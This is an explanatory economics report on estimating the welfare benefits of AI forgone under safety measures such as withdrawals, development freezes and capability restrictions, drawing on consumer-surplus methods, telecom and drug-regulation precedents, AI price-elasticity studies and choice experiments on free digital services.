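# Measuring the Welfare Value of AI for Safety Cost-Benefit Decisions

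## What a safety decision needs to know about AI's benefits

Cost-benefit analysis compares, in money, what people gain from a policy with what they give up for it. Governments routinely apply it to railways and pollution limits. For an AI safety measure, the gain is the harm it would prevent, and the loss is the benefits of AI that people would have to do without. The methods for estimating those lost benefits come from the economics of new goods, and economists have begun to apply them to AI in the last two years.

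Suppose a government is considering a one-year halt to training AI models stronger than today's. Politicians have started to ask for something close to this. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has also urged a pause, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A legislator voting on a one-year halt would want to know what people would lose in that year. Guthmann (2026) had seen no great analysis of this question and raised it on a discussion forum in September, in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*

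Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that American users were getting about $183 billion a year of value from AI tools by July 2026, beyond what they paid. This is an estimate of total value, and it would be a mistake to enter it as the cost of the halt. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Surplus, payment and compensation

Imagine a free chatbot with three users. Ana, who runs a small business with it, would pay up to $60 a month rather than go without. Ben, a student, would pay up to $15, and Chloe, who uses it occasionally, would pay up to $3. Each amount is that person's willingness to pay (WTP), the most they would give up to get the good. Consumer surplus is WTP minus the price paid, summed over users. Because the chatbot is free, the surplus is $60 + $15 + $3 = $78 a month.

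The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) define producer surplus as the amount sellers receive above the cost of producing each unit. If each user costs the company $5 a month to serve and nobody pays, producer surplus is minus $15 a month. Adding this to consumer surplus gives a total value of $63 a month.

If the company now charges $20, Ben and Chloe stop using the chatbot. Ana pays and keeps a surplus of $40. The company earns $20 and spends $5, which leaves a producer surplus of $15. Total value falls from $63 to $55 while revenue rises from zero to $20, so anyone measuring the chatbot's value by its sales would think it had become more valuable.

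GDP misses the same value, because it adds up what a country produces and uses price to stand in for value. It can even rise when people are worse off. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out that an accident may raise GDP through the spending on repairs. For AI, the gap between what users gain and what they pay looks wide. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who put American users' surplus for 2024 at roughly $97 billion, against about $7 billion of US revenue for four leading AI companies. The surplus estimate rests on survey answers, which may be too high, but even a tenth of it would exceed the revenue. Earlier technologies show a similar pattern. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only around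 3 percent of the social returns from major technological advances in the later twentieth century.

When a decision would take the chatbot away from people who already use it, the question is their willingness to accept (WTA), the least each person would take to give it up. Ana might want $80 a month, Ben $17 and Chloe $3, for a total of $100, which is more than the $78 they would pay for it. The EPA notes that economists expect the two measures to be nearly equal when the sums are small relative to a household's wealth and the good has substitutes. Chloe can go back to a search engine, but Ana has rebuilt her bookkeeping around the chatbot. Her savings limit what she could pay for it, but not what she would demand to give it up. For a paying subscriber, WTA is already net of the price, since a person who gives up a subscription also stops paying for it.

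Compensating variation is the sum of money that would return a person to the level of wellbeing they had before a change. If the change is a loss, this is the least they would accept as compensation, which is their WTA. If it is a gain, this is the most they could pay without ending up worse off than before, which is their WTP.

Neither willingness to pay (WTP) nor willingness to accept (WTA) clearly fits a halt to stronger models. WTP measures from wellbeing without the improvement, and WTA measures from wellbeing with it. Nobody has the next model yet, which points to WTP, but someone who regards next year's model as already owed to them will measure from the higher level and report a bigger loss. Economists link the choice of starting point to views about who has a right to what, and data alone will not settle it.

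### Withdrawal, freeze and restriction

The forgone benefit of a safety measure is the welfare people would have had without it minus the welfare they have with it. If the measure goes ahead, nobody will observe the world without it. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public decisions, calls that world "business as usual" and assumes that firms and households in it go on pursuing their aims. The analyst does not count "deadweight", meaning whatever would have happened anyway, as an effect of the measure.

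There are three kinds of AI safety measures, and each has its own counterfactual. The losses below are for Ana, Ben and Chloe over one year.

| Measure | What it does | Without it | With it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Removes AI already in use | Users keep today's chatbot | Users fall back on search engines, colleagues and their own effort | $1,200 |
| Freeze | Halts the development of stronger models | A stronger model arrives in mid-year | Users keep today's model, with better tools around it | $120 |
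| Restriction | Limits what available models may do | Ben can ask detailed chemistry questions | The same chatbot refuses them | $48 |

The withdrawal figure is the $100 monthly WTA multiplied by twelve, which is the whole annual value of current AI to these users. For the restriction figure, we assume that Ben would want $4 a month to give up the chemistry answers. Ana and Chloe lose nothing because they never ask for them.

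The loss from the freeze takes more steps to calculate. Suppose the stronger model would have been worth an extra $30 a month to the three of them together, or $180 over the half-year of the freeze. Work on the old model would still continue. Guthmann lists several kinds of progress that could carry on under a pause: fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small scale), better harnesses (the software that connects a model to tools), new ways of organising companies around AI, and more efficient use of data centers. If engineers with no new model to train make such improvements worth $10 a month, and would not otherwise have made them, the loss falls to $20 a month, or $120 over the half-year.

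Economists have priced delay in this way before. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, counted the consumer surplus lost while US regulation delayed voice messaging and cellular telephones. Hausman also showed that the surplus from a new service is already net of what consumers would have gained from the older product it displaces, so long as the older product stays on sale at its old price.

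Holding technology constant, a common shortcut in regulatory analysis, gives badly wrong results for AI safety decisions. The US rulebook for such analysis is Circular A-4, whose 2003 version the White House (2025) put back in force. The Mercatus Center, a policy research center, quotes its warning that assuming unchanging technology where change is likely will overstate both the benefits and the costs of a rule. For a freeze on AI, the same assumption would understate both. If models were not going to improve, halting their improvement would forgo no benefits and prevent no harms.

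The benefits and costs of a freeze also depend on how developers use the computers that would have trained the next model. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), learning about safety is 2.16 times as fast as usual during a pause that moves research computing into safety research, but half as fast as usual during a pause that moves all of it to serving current models. The second kind of pause would presumably be better for users in the meantime, since more computing for today's models should mean lower prices or looser limits. Users' losses also depend on how quickly developers catch up after the year-long freeze. If they catch up quickly, the losses end soon after the freeze does, but if every later model arrives a year late, the losses continue for as long as AI would have kept improving.

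For most safety proposals, therefore, the analysis should count only the benefits of AI that the proposal would change, not AI's total value. The Green Book illustrates the general rule with a railway to a new town, which needs tracks, stations and signals. An official choosing between signalling systems should not credit the signals with the benefits of the whole line. Similarly, a proposal that leaves today's chatbots running should not count their value as a cost.

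The choice of number can decide the outcome. Suppose the government estimates that a freeze would spare our three users $500 of expected harm. The freeze passes if the foregone benefit is $120, and would still pass if the true loss were four times as large. But it fails if the government uses $1,200 instead. The UK government calls the estimate at which a decision flips the "switching value", and asks its officials to calculate it. Here the switching value is $500, so a rough figure for the increment is good enough, and a more precise figure for the total would not help.

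The total is not a safe upper limit either. If the next model would have led to a treatment for a common disease, a year without that model could reduce welfare more than a year without any of today's chatbots.

Real proposals do not always fit one kind. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the US government block particular models. As long as rival models stay on the market, users lose only the blocked model's advantage over the next best one. That advantage may be small where several companies sell similar products and large where one company is well ahead.

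### What a full account would include

The example deals almost entirely with users. A full account of what a safety measure takes away would also cover firms' profits, output at work, science and health, and AI's effects on people who do not use it.

Profits are conceptually the simplest entry. A company that has to cancel a product loses the producer surplus from it, but some customers move to competitors, so the analyst counts the net change across companies.

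Productivity gains at work are harder to account for. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant at different times, and found that it raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 14 percent on average. That gain could go to the agents as higher pay, to the employer as profit or to customers as lower prices. Such gains eventually reach GDP, and Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, judged in March 2026 that the newest aggregate data had begun to show them. They also overlap with users' surplus. Nearly half the respondents in the March 2026 survey of AI users by Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the tools for work, so the sums they demanded to give up the tools probably already include part of the gain at work. Adding a separate productivity estimate would count that part twice.

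How long AI's productivity gains last matters as much as their size. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innovations whose effect on productivity growth fades once everyone has adopted them from two types with long-lasting effects: general-purpose technologies and inventions in the method of invention. If stronger AI belongs to the first group, a freeze postpones a one-off gain. But if it speeds up invention itself, a one-year freeze could leave the economy behind its earlier path for a long time.

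Much of the value of AI in science and health would go to people who never used the AI. A patient who takes a drug that AI helped discover will not report that benefit in a survey about chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their total leaves out any change in the rate of scientific discovery. To price lives saved, governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount they assign to a reduction in risk that would prevent one expected death. Applying the VSL to next year's model also requires an estimate of how many deaths the model would prevent, which is harder to find than the VSL itself.

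Effects on other people can also count against AI. A non-user externality is a cost or benefit that a product's users create for people who do not use it. A swindler who writes more convincing emails with a chatbot is willing to pay for it, and consumer surplus counts that willingness as welfare but omits the victims' losses. A restriction that stopped the swindler would have a negative foregone benefit on this entry. Because the harm that a safety measure prevents is also the reason for adopting it, the analyst has to count that harm only once.

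In principle, a decision should account for all of these entries. According to the EPA's guidance, incomplete accounting can mislead about whether a policy does net good, as well as how much. In practice, an effect that nobody quantifies counts as zero in the total, and for AI the entries that are hardest to quantify, especially science, may be among the largest.

### Three tests for any method

The first test of a method is which counterfactual it measures. A survey that asks people how much money they would accept to give up every AI tool for a month measures the value they lose in a short withdrawal. It does not measure what they would pay for next year's model, and the result may not scale up to a long withdrawal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to go without for a year.

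A method must also specify whose welfare it counts. The Green Book counts residents of the United Kingdom. An American account on the same principle would leave out users abroad, although a halt in American laboratories would also hold back the models they use. Within a country, richer people can pay more for the same benefit, and standard practice weighs every dollar equally. The Green Book also allows officials to multiply a group's gains and losses by the ratio of national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3, if they also show the unweighted figures. A $10 loss to a group with half the national median income then counts as nearly $25.

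The last test, and the hardest one for a freeze, is whether the method can value AI that nobody has used yet. Hausman could put a price on the delay to voice messaging because the service was on sale by the time of the study, and four years of sales data showed how demand responded to price. A government weighing a freeze has to decide when evidence of behaviour exists only for the models people already have. It can ask people what they would pay for a future model described to them, but the Green Book ranks such answers below evidence from actual behaviour because they are often biased or inconsistent.

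## Market demand: valuing new services and the cost of regulatory delay

When a product is on sale, economists can infer what people would lose without it from how they respond to its price. The central idea, from the British economist John Hicks in 1940, is that a good nobody can buy is like a good priced so high that nobody wants to buy it. The lowest such price is called the reservation price. For consumers, launching a product is therefore equivalent to cutting its price from the reservation price to the actual price, and banning it is equivalent to raising the price back. Erwin Rothbarth gave the idea a rigorous mathematical form in 1941.

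Suppose a transcription service has 1,000 subscribers at $10 a month and loses 50 of them for every dollar it adds to the price. At $30, the reservation price, it has no subscribers left. At $10, subscribers gain between almost nothing and almost $20 a month, depending on the most they would pay, and the average gain is $10. Consumer surplus is therefore $10,000 a month, which is the area of the triangle between the demand curve and the price on a graph of price against quantity.

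In practice nobody observes the whole curve. In the 1997 study of telephone services, Hausman estimated the curve at prices where sales had taken place and used a formula to extend it to higher prices. Hausman's exact measure was the compensating variation, which accounts for how a higher price leaves people with less to spend on everything else. This correction is small when the service takes up a small share of people's income.

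### Voice messaging

Voice messaging was voicemail run from the telephone company's network. Hausman used sales figures from eighteen US states for 1991 to 1994, where prices ranged from $2.80 to $11 a month. He regressed the number of subscribers on price, controlling for lasting differences between states and for growth as more people heard about the service.

A plain regression gave a price elasticity of -0.82. But companies may charge more where demand is strong, which hides part of customers' response to price. So Hausman used prices in other states to isolate price differences caused by the cost of equipment, which companies bought in a national market. This roughly doubled the estimated elasticity, to -1.61, with a standard error of 0.52.

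Hausman first used a constant-elasticity demand curve to convert this elasticity into a welfare gain. On such a curve, a one percent rise in price reduces sales by the same percentage at every price. This gave a gain of $1.27 billion a year. Demand on the curve never reaches zero, so the reservation price is infinite, but the area under the curve is finite if the elasticity is greater than one in absolute value. The plain regression's elasticity of -0.82 would have given an infinite gain.

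Hausman then tried a straight-line demand curve with the same slope at the average price of $8 a month. Demand reached zero at about $13, which cut the estimated gain to $480 million. For a high estimate, Hausman reasoned that a small business without voicemail would need a second telephone line at about $25 a month, and used that as the reservation price. The estimated gain was then $2.1 billion. Hausman does not explain this increase, which is puzzling because stopping the original curve at $25 should give a smaller area than extending it indefinitely.

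In 1981, the telephone company AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, for permission to offer voicemail. The FCC refused, partly because it feared that AT&T would subsidize voicemail from its telephone business. The court judgment that broke up AT&T then barred the new local companies from offering it until 1988. They launched it in 1990, five to seven years later than they otherwise would have. If demand and prices in 1988 would have been the same as in 1994, customers lost $1.27 billion in 1988 alone. If the price would have been 50 percent higher than in 1994, they lost about $1.1 billion.

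### Cellular telephones

Hausman estimated the demand for cellular service using prices and subscriber numbers from the thirty largest US metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993. The estimated price elasticity was -0.51. Because this is less than one in absolute value, the area under a constant-elasticity demand curve is infinite, so Hausman had to cut the curve off at a maximum price. Using the price charged in 1985, when the industry's data began, gave a gain of $49.8 billion a year, with a standard error of $22.6 billion. A linear demand curve gave $24.2 billion a year.

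Hausman raised the bottom of the range from $24 billion to $31 billion because the linear demand curve seemed to imply a reservation price of about $97 a month, yet some customers were already paying $125. This adjustment appears to rest on an error. The average bill was $48.84, and a linear demand curve with this elasticity reaches zero demand about $97 above the average bill, at roughly $145. The curve therefore already allows for customers who pay $125, and the range remains $24 billion to $50 billion.

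Cellular technology was ready in the early 1970s, but Americans could not buy the service until 1983. For years the FCC wavered over whether AT&T should have a monopoly, be excluded, or share the market with competitors. Meanwhile, companies in Scandinavia and Japan were selling the service with equipment AT&T had invented. Hausman estimates that the delay lasted seven to ten years and cost consumers close to $100 billion, but does not show a year-by-year calculation.

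The estimated loss for 1983 depends heavily on the prices and demand assumed for cellular service. If Americans could have bought the service at 1994 prices and had wanted it as much as they did in 1994, the loss that year was $49.8 billion. With prices 50 percent higher, it was $33.5 billion, and if demand was also half as strong, it was $16.7 billion.

### Objections to the telephone estimates

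Ariel Pakes, an economist who commented on Hausman's paper, believed that the losses were very large but was not persuaded by the method. Consumer surplus depends on demand at prices that no company has ever charged, so the estimate depends largely on the formula assumed for the demand curve. Pakes also objected that the model left out the prices of close substitutes, such as answering machines and car phones. Prices in other states may also be a poor guide to costs, since a nationwide rise in demand would push prices up everywhere. The straight-line estimate is a lower bound only if the true demand curve flattens out as the price rises. If the curve bends the other way, demand reaches zero at a lower price and the surplus is smaller than the straight line implies.

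Pakes found it hard to imagine that the businessperson who most valued a cellular telephone would not pay $100 a month for one. With tens of millions of subscribers, this rough check was enough to convince him that the loss was enormous.

The other commentator, Gregory Rosston, was deputy chief economist at the FCC and questioned the counterfactual. The FCC's plans of 1974 and 1975 would have given the cellular spectrum to a single company, so an earlier launch might have meant a monopoly instead of two competing networks. Equipment would also have been much more expensive. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so a price only 50 percent above the 1994 level looks far too low for an earlier launch. Rosston also suggested that the FCC may have withheld permission for voice messaging in order to press the telephone companies to open their networks to competitors, which could have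 been worth more to consumers than voicemail.

Hausman replied that consumers were the real pawns in such bargaining. He calculated that subsidizing voicemail from telephone bills would have cost consumers less than $100,000, compared with a gain of more than $1 billion. This answers the FCC's stated fear well, but it does not answer Rosston's point about bargaining, because Hausman does not estimate what open networks were worth.

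Rosston's objection about equipment prices would also apply to AI. The price of a given level of AI capability has been falling faster than handset prices did, so a model released a year earlier would have cost its users more. Valuing the lost year at later prices would therefore overstate the forgone benefit.

### The 1962 drug rules

American drug regulation, which Sam Peltzman studied in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), is a closer precedent for AI safety than Hausman's examples, in which regulators were protecting competition. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. They already had to show that it was safe. Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half after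 the change.

Peltzman estimated demand curves for new drugs and used them to calculate the surplus patients lost when fewer drugs arrived. He then subtracted the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs. The result was a net loss to consumers comparable to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

Critics, including Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins in 1975, disputed the estimates, and Peltzman defended them. The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on whether doctors find out for themselves which drugs are useless. An economist can estimate the waste from the fall in sales as doctors learn this, but if they never learn it, sales hold up and a useless drug appears valuable when judged by its demand curve. Federal reviewers later judged about three in ten of the products approved between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective, which suggests that doctors' experience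 had not been enough to drive them off the market.

Rare disasters are even harder to detect in sales figures. A rule that prevents one disaster like thalidomide every thirty years will seem to have only costs in most of the years an economist might study. Anyone who uses demand curves to value an AI safety measure has to estimate the harm it prevents from other evidence.

### How buyers of AI respond to price

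Software developers pay for AI models by the token, a fragment of text. Most of the evidence on how they respond to price comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where they can switch between hundreds of models.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the price elasticity of demand using the fact that several companies often run the same open-source model at different prices. Across all models and providers, the elasticity was -0.55, but this estimate mixes the effects of price and quality, because better models tend to cost more. Among providers of the same model, the elasticity was -1.08. It was -1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, after also accounting for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity.

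*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found a far weaker relationship between price and use. Across models on OpenRouter, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of about -0.06.

The estimates differ because they measure different things. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models at different prices. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $2 per million tokens and was among the most heavily used, while IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro cost less than four cents and attracted little use. Developers were paying for quality, so the comparison cannot show how use of Claude would have changed if Anthropic had doubled its price. Aubakirova and colleagues do not claim to measure cause and effect.

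Demirer and colleagues held quality constant, but they measured how readily customers switch between sellers of the same product. A developer who switches to a cheaper provider counts as lost demand for the original one, but keeps using the same model and loses almost nothing. Some switching happens automatically, because OpenRouter's software can send requests to cheaper providers. If every provider raised its price together, fewer customers would leave, so Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller than their estimate.

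Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated a figure in between. They compared versions of different models, controlling for measured capability, speed and other features. A 1 percent higher price was associated with a market share about 0.69 percent lower (95 percent range: 0.32 to 1.07). If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, the true response to price is stronger.

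Zhang and colleagues also looked for an event that changed prices for reasons unrelated to quality. They considered January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released models at about a tenth of its competitors' prices, but the competitors hardly changed their own posted prices. When the researchers applied the same calculation to other eight-week periods, they got similar results, so the DeepSeek launch added no new information.

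Larger price cuts followed in 2026, when OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, from July 27 to August 14. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level and use of Luna to 13.8 times. Most of the share they gained came from other companies' models, so the jump mainly shows how easily developers switch. OpenAI also lowered Terra's price by 20 percent and Luna's by 80 percent on July 30 (Willison, 2026), so the jump can't be attributed to a single price change.

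Market-wide changes are also hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September, while the top 1 percent of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. Spending that falls along with prices would suggest an elasticity below one, but businesses were also moving to cheaper models, which lowers the average price even if no seller changes its prices.

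### Ten times spending, or less than half of it

Suppose the elasticity of demand for AI access is -1.1, close to the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, and customers spend $1 billion a year. The consumer surplus is $10 billion if demand follows a constant-elasticity curve and $450 million if it follows a straight line.

If *e* is the elasticity without its minus sign (here 1.1), the quantity sold on the constant-elasticity curve is proportional to the price raised to the power of −*e*. The area under this curve above today's price is spending ÷ (*e* − 1), or spending divided by 0.1. On the straight line, demand reaches zero when the price has risen by today's price ÷ *e*, so the triangle above today's price has an area of spending ÷ (2*e*), or spending divided by 2.2.

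| Size of the elasticity | Surplus on a constant-elasticity curve | Surplus on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Infinite | 1.00 × spending |
| 0.9 | Infinite | 0.56 × spending |
| 1.05 | 20 × spending | 0.48 × spending |
| 1.1 | 10 × spending | 0.45 × spending |
| 1.3 | 3.3 × spending | 0.38 × spending |
| 1.6 | 1.7 × spending | 0.31 × spending |
| 2.0 | 1 × spending | 0.25 × spending |

The constant-elasticity and straight-line demand curves are nearly identical over the range of prices for which data exist. If the price rises by 10 percent, sales fall by 10 percent on the constant-elasticity curve and 11 percent on the straight line, a difference too small for any study of ordinary price changes to detect. If the price doubles, however, sales fall to 47 percent of their original level on the constant-elasticity curve and to zero on the straight line.

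About 79 percent of the $10 billion comes from prices above ten times today's, and half comes from prices above a thousand times today's, where only 0.05 percent of current use would remain. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a few hypothetical customers who would pay almost any price. Such customers may exist, since a company that has built its product around a model might pay a hundred times the current price for a while before shutting down. But sales at current prices provide no evidence of how many there are.

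The elasticity matters much less on the straight-line demand curve than on the constant-elasticity curve. Raising *e* from 0.9 to 1.3, about one standard error either side of the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, reduces the surplus from 0.56 to 0.38 times spending on the straight line, and from infinity to 3.3 times spending on the constant-elasticity curve. If the elasticity for the whole market is below one, as Demirer and colleagues' argument implies it may well be, the constant-elasticity curve gives no usable answer, as happened with cellular telephones.

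The assumed shape of the demand curve could decide whether a withdrawal passes a cost-benefit test. If removing AI access from these customers for a year would prevent $2 billion of expected harm, the measure passes easily with a straight-line demand curve but fails by a wide margin with a constant-elasticity curve. A more precise estimate of elasticity would not resolve the difference, because both calculations use the same elasticity.

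An analyst can narrow the gap by estimating the cost of the next best alternative, as Hausman did with the second telephone line. Nobody would pay more for AI than the cost of getting the same result another way. If the alternative costs ten times as much as AI, the constant-elasticity curve stops at that price and the surplus falls from 10 to 2.1 times spending. If it costs a hundred times as much, the surplus is 3.7 times spending. In a withdrawal, the alternative might be an employee's time, which has a known price. In a freeze, it is today's model, perhaps with more attempts and human checking. This method limits the surplus for tasks that today's model can do at greater expense, but not for tasks it cannot do at all.

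### Models not yet on sale, and models given away

No one can estimate a demand curve for a model that has never been on sale. Pakes pointed out that economists may be able to get around this by estimating demand for product characteristics and then valuing a new combination of them before launch.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much market share a version of an AI model gains from greater capability and how much it loses from a higher price. Dividing the first by the second gives the price increase that would cancel out a gain in capability. On their main estimates, a model one standard deviation more capable than another could charge about 53 times as much and keep the same share, but the multiple runs from about 13 to more than 5,000 across the 95 percent range for the price response. The low end is more believable because any advantages of expensive models that benchmarks miss would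 make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. The range is still too wide for estimating the cost of a freeze.

Better estimates would require companies to change a model's price without changing the model. Fradkin (2025) makes this point in *Demand for LLMs* and adds that customers may respond more to a lasting price cut than to a brief one. These price changes are rare for the leading models. Demirer and colleagues found that providers of closed-source models, whose weights are not public, changed their prices in only 1.8 percent of weeks, compared with 5.5 percent for open-source models. Their elasticity estimate therefore comes entirely from open-source models, which accounted for less than half of use on OpenRouter.

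OpenRouter also has no data on people who use ChatGPT and similar apps directly. Many of them pay nothing, and subscribers usually pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra question costs neither group anything. When every user faces a price of zero, economists observe only one point on the demand curve and cannot tell how steep it is. The formulas above also fail for free users, because any multiple of zero spending is zero. To learn what free users would lose without the product, researchers have to create prices themselves by offering people money to give it up.

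## Choice experiments on free digital services

Suppose a researcher offers a Facebook user $50 to stay off the site for a month. The user will refuse if their willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest sum they would take to give up the month, is above $50. If the researcher makes such offers to thousands of people and picks each sum at random, the share who refuse a given sum is the share whose WTA is above it. Plotting these shares against the sums gives a demand curve for a product that has no price. Because the sums are random, they aren't systematically higher where demand is stronger, a problem Hausman had to correct for with voicemail prices.

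Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, put this question to 2,885 American Facebook users in the summers of 2016 and 2017, with offers between $1 and $1,000. They told respondents that they would pick one person in every 200 and carry out that person's choice. If that person had agreed to leave Facebook, they got the money a month later, after the researchers had checked that they had stayed away. The experiment was incentive-compatible because respondents could not influence the sum, so their best strategy was to accept only if it exceeded what a month of Facebook was worth to them.

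In an earlier version under the same title, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2018) fitted a curve to the answers. For 2016 it was:

ln(share who keep Facebook ÷ share who give it up) = 1.2 − 0.309 × ln(offer in dollars)

On this curve, 77 percent of users keep Facebook when offered $1, 62 percent at $10, 44 percent at $100 and 28 percent at $1,000. Users split evenly at $48.49, where the right-hand side equals zero, so this is the median WTA for a month without Facebook in 2016. The median fell to $37.76 in 2017, but the 95 percent confidence intervals ($32 to $72 in 2016, $27 to $52 in 2017) overlap so much that the fall may be due to chance.

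As one would expect, users who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there wanted more money to leave. Those who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less, as one would expect if these sites are partial substitutes for Facebook.

### Search, email and maps

To cover a wider range of services, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Google Surveys, where readers answer a question to unlock an article. They collected 64,940 answers across eight categories of services. Each respondent considered a hypothetical offer of money to give up a whole category, such as all search engines, for a year.

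| Category | Median WTA for a year, 2016 | Median WTA for a year, 2017 | 95 percent range, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 | $13,947 to $22,080 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 | $6,886 to $10,218 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 | $2,687 to $5,051 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 | $940 to $1,490 |
| Online shopping | $634 | $842 | $700 to $1,020 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 | $240 to $432 |
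| Music | $140 | $168 | $129 to $217 |
| Messaging | $135 | $155 | $114 to $210 |

The 2017 figures add up to more than $32,000, roughly the median American's income that year. Such a total is possible, since income does not cap WTA and many people need search and email for their jobs, but it is a reason to be careful with the dollar amounts.

Values also depend heavily on who else uses a service. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, where students' choices could be carried out, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, €97 to give up Facebook and nothing to give up Twitter. The WhatsApp figure is several times what the median American wanted to give up all messaging apps for a year. In interviews, the students said they relied on WhatsApp to coordinate with family, friends and classmates.

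### From the median user to all users

A cost-benefit analysis needs the total loss, which is the average WTA multiplied by the number of users. The median can be far below the average when a few people want very large sums. In the 2016 Facebook data, the area under the fitted curve between $1 and $1,000 gives an average of about $350 a month, seven times the median. Extending the curve to $10,000 raises the average to about $2,100, and extending it without limit makes the average infinite. For 200 million users, the median implies a loss of about $10 billion a month, and the average cut off at $1,000 implies $70 billion.

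Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a good reason to report only medians. When they replaced 800 of 1,500 answers with random ones, the median fell only from about $48 to $46, while the average calculated up to $1,000 rose to $431. Careless respondents who refuse $1,000 to give up Facebook can't be distinguished from people who value it that highly. Cost-benefit decisions require the average, and a larger sample would not fix this problem because it would also contain more careless respondents.

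### Adding free goods to growth

GDP-B is a proposed supplement to GDP that adds the consumer surplus from new and free goods. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) calculated how much Facebook would add to American growth between 2003, just before its launch, and 2017. Pooling the answers from both summers gave them a median WTA of $42.17 a month, or $506 a year.

The simpler method adds to GDP the extra income that users would need to be as well off without the free good. This amount was zero in 2003 and $506 for each of 202 million users in 2017, which adds $102 billion to a GDP of $19.39 trillion. Including it raises real GDP growth over the fourteen years by 0.68 percentage points, or about 0.05 points a year.

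The other method treats Facebook's arrival as a fall in price from the reservation price, as Hausman did with telephone services. The researchers fitted a straight line to the share of users who kept Facebook at each offer and took the point where it reached zero as the reservation price. This was $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, which implies that Facebook added 0.11 percentage points a year to growth.

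The higher figure is sensitive to how the reservation price is estimated. The straight line leaves out the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers. Including them raises the reservation price to $8,126 and the welfare gain by 2017 from $231 billion to just over $1 trillion. Setting the reservation price at twice the current value, a rule of thumb the researchers take from Hausman's work on breakfast cereal, lowers the gain to about $51 billion. The main estimate of the reservation price is also hard to reconcile with the data, because $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars is about $233 a month in 2017 dollars, and more than a fifth of respondents refused $1,000 a month.

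These figures measure growth in value, so they could easily be misused in a decision about withdrawing a service. Marginal Revolution's *Valuing free goods* quotes the $231 billion together with an average of $16 billion a year, which is the yearly growth in Facebook's value rather than the value of a year of Facebook. The $102 billion is the closer match for the loss from removing Facebook in 2017, subject to the problem with medians.

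Brynjolfsson and colleagues also valued a single product feature, which is what an AI restriction would remove. They asked 213 Dutch students for the smallest payment they would accept to give up their smartphone cameras for a month, then drew a random price. If the price exceeded a student's figure, the student could receive that price for having the cameras covered with tamper-proof tape, though the researchers carried this out for only one student in fifty. Misstating the figure could only get a student a worse deal. The fitted median was €68 a month, with a 95 percent range of €34 to €137, whereas the camera parts in leading phones cost $20 to $35 to make. A similar experiment could block one chatbot capability and leave the rest working.

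### The contingent-valuation dispute

Economists argued about using surveys to measure value long before Facebook existed. In one survey method, contingent valuation, people are asked what they would pay for something that has no market price, or what they would accept to give it up. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a team led by the economist Richard Carson asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median answer was about $30 per household, which implied $2.8 billion for the whole country, mostly from people who would never visit the coast.

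In 2012 Carson and Hausman debated the method in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Hausman called it hopeless for three reasons: people do not do what they say they would, WTA far exceeds willingness to pay (WTP), and answers barely respond to how much of the good is at stake. In a well-known example of the last problem, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from ponds of waste oil, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Hausman concluded that respondents often make up their answers on the spot.

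Carson replied that well-designed surveys do detect differences in quantity, and that refusing to use surveys also has drawbacks. Leaving a good out of an analysis because it has no price implicitly values it at zero, while a regulation that forbids any damage to it implicitly values it at infinity. Carson's argument is persuasive when the alternative is to value the good at zero, but it does not justify deciding a close case with an unreliable estimate.

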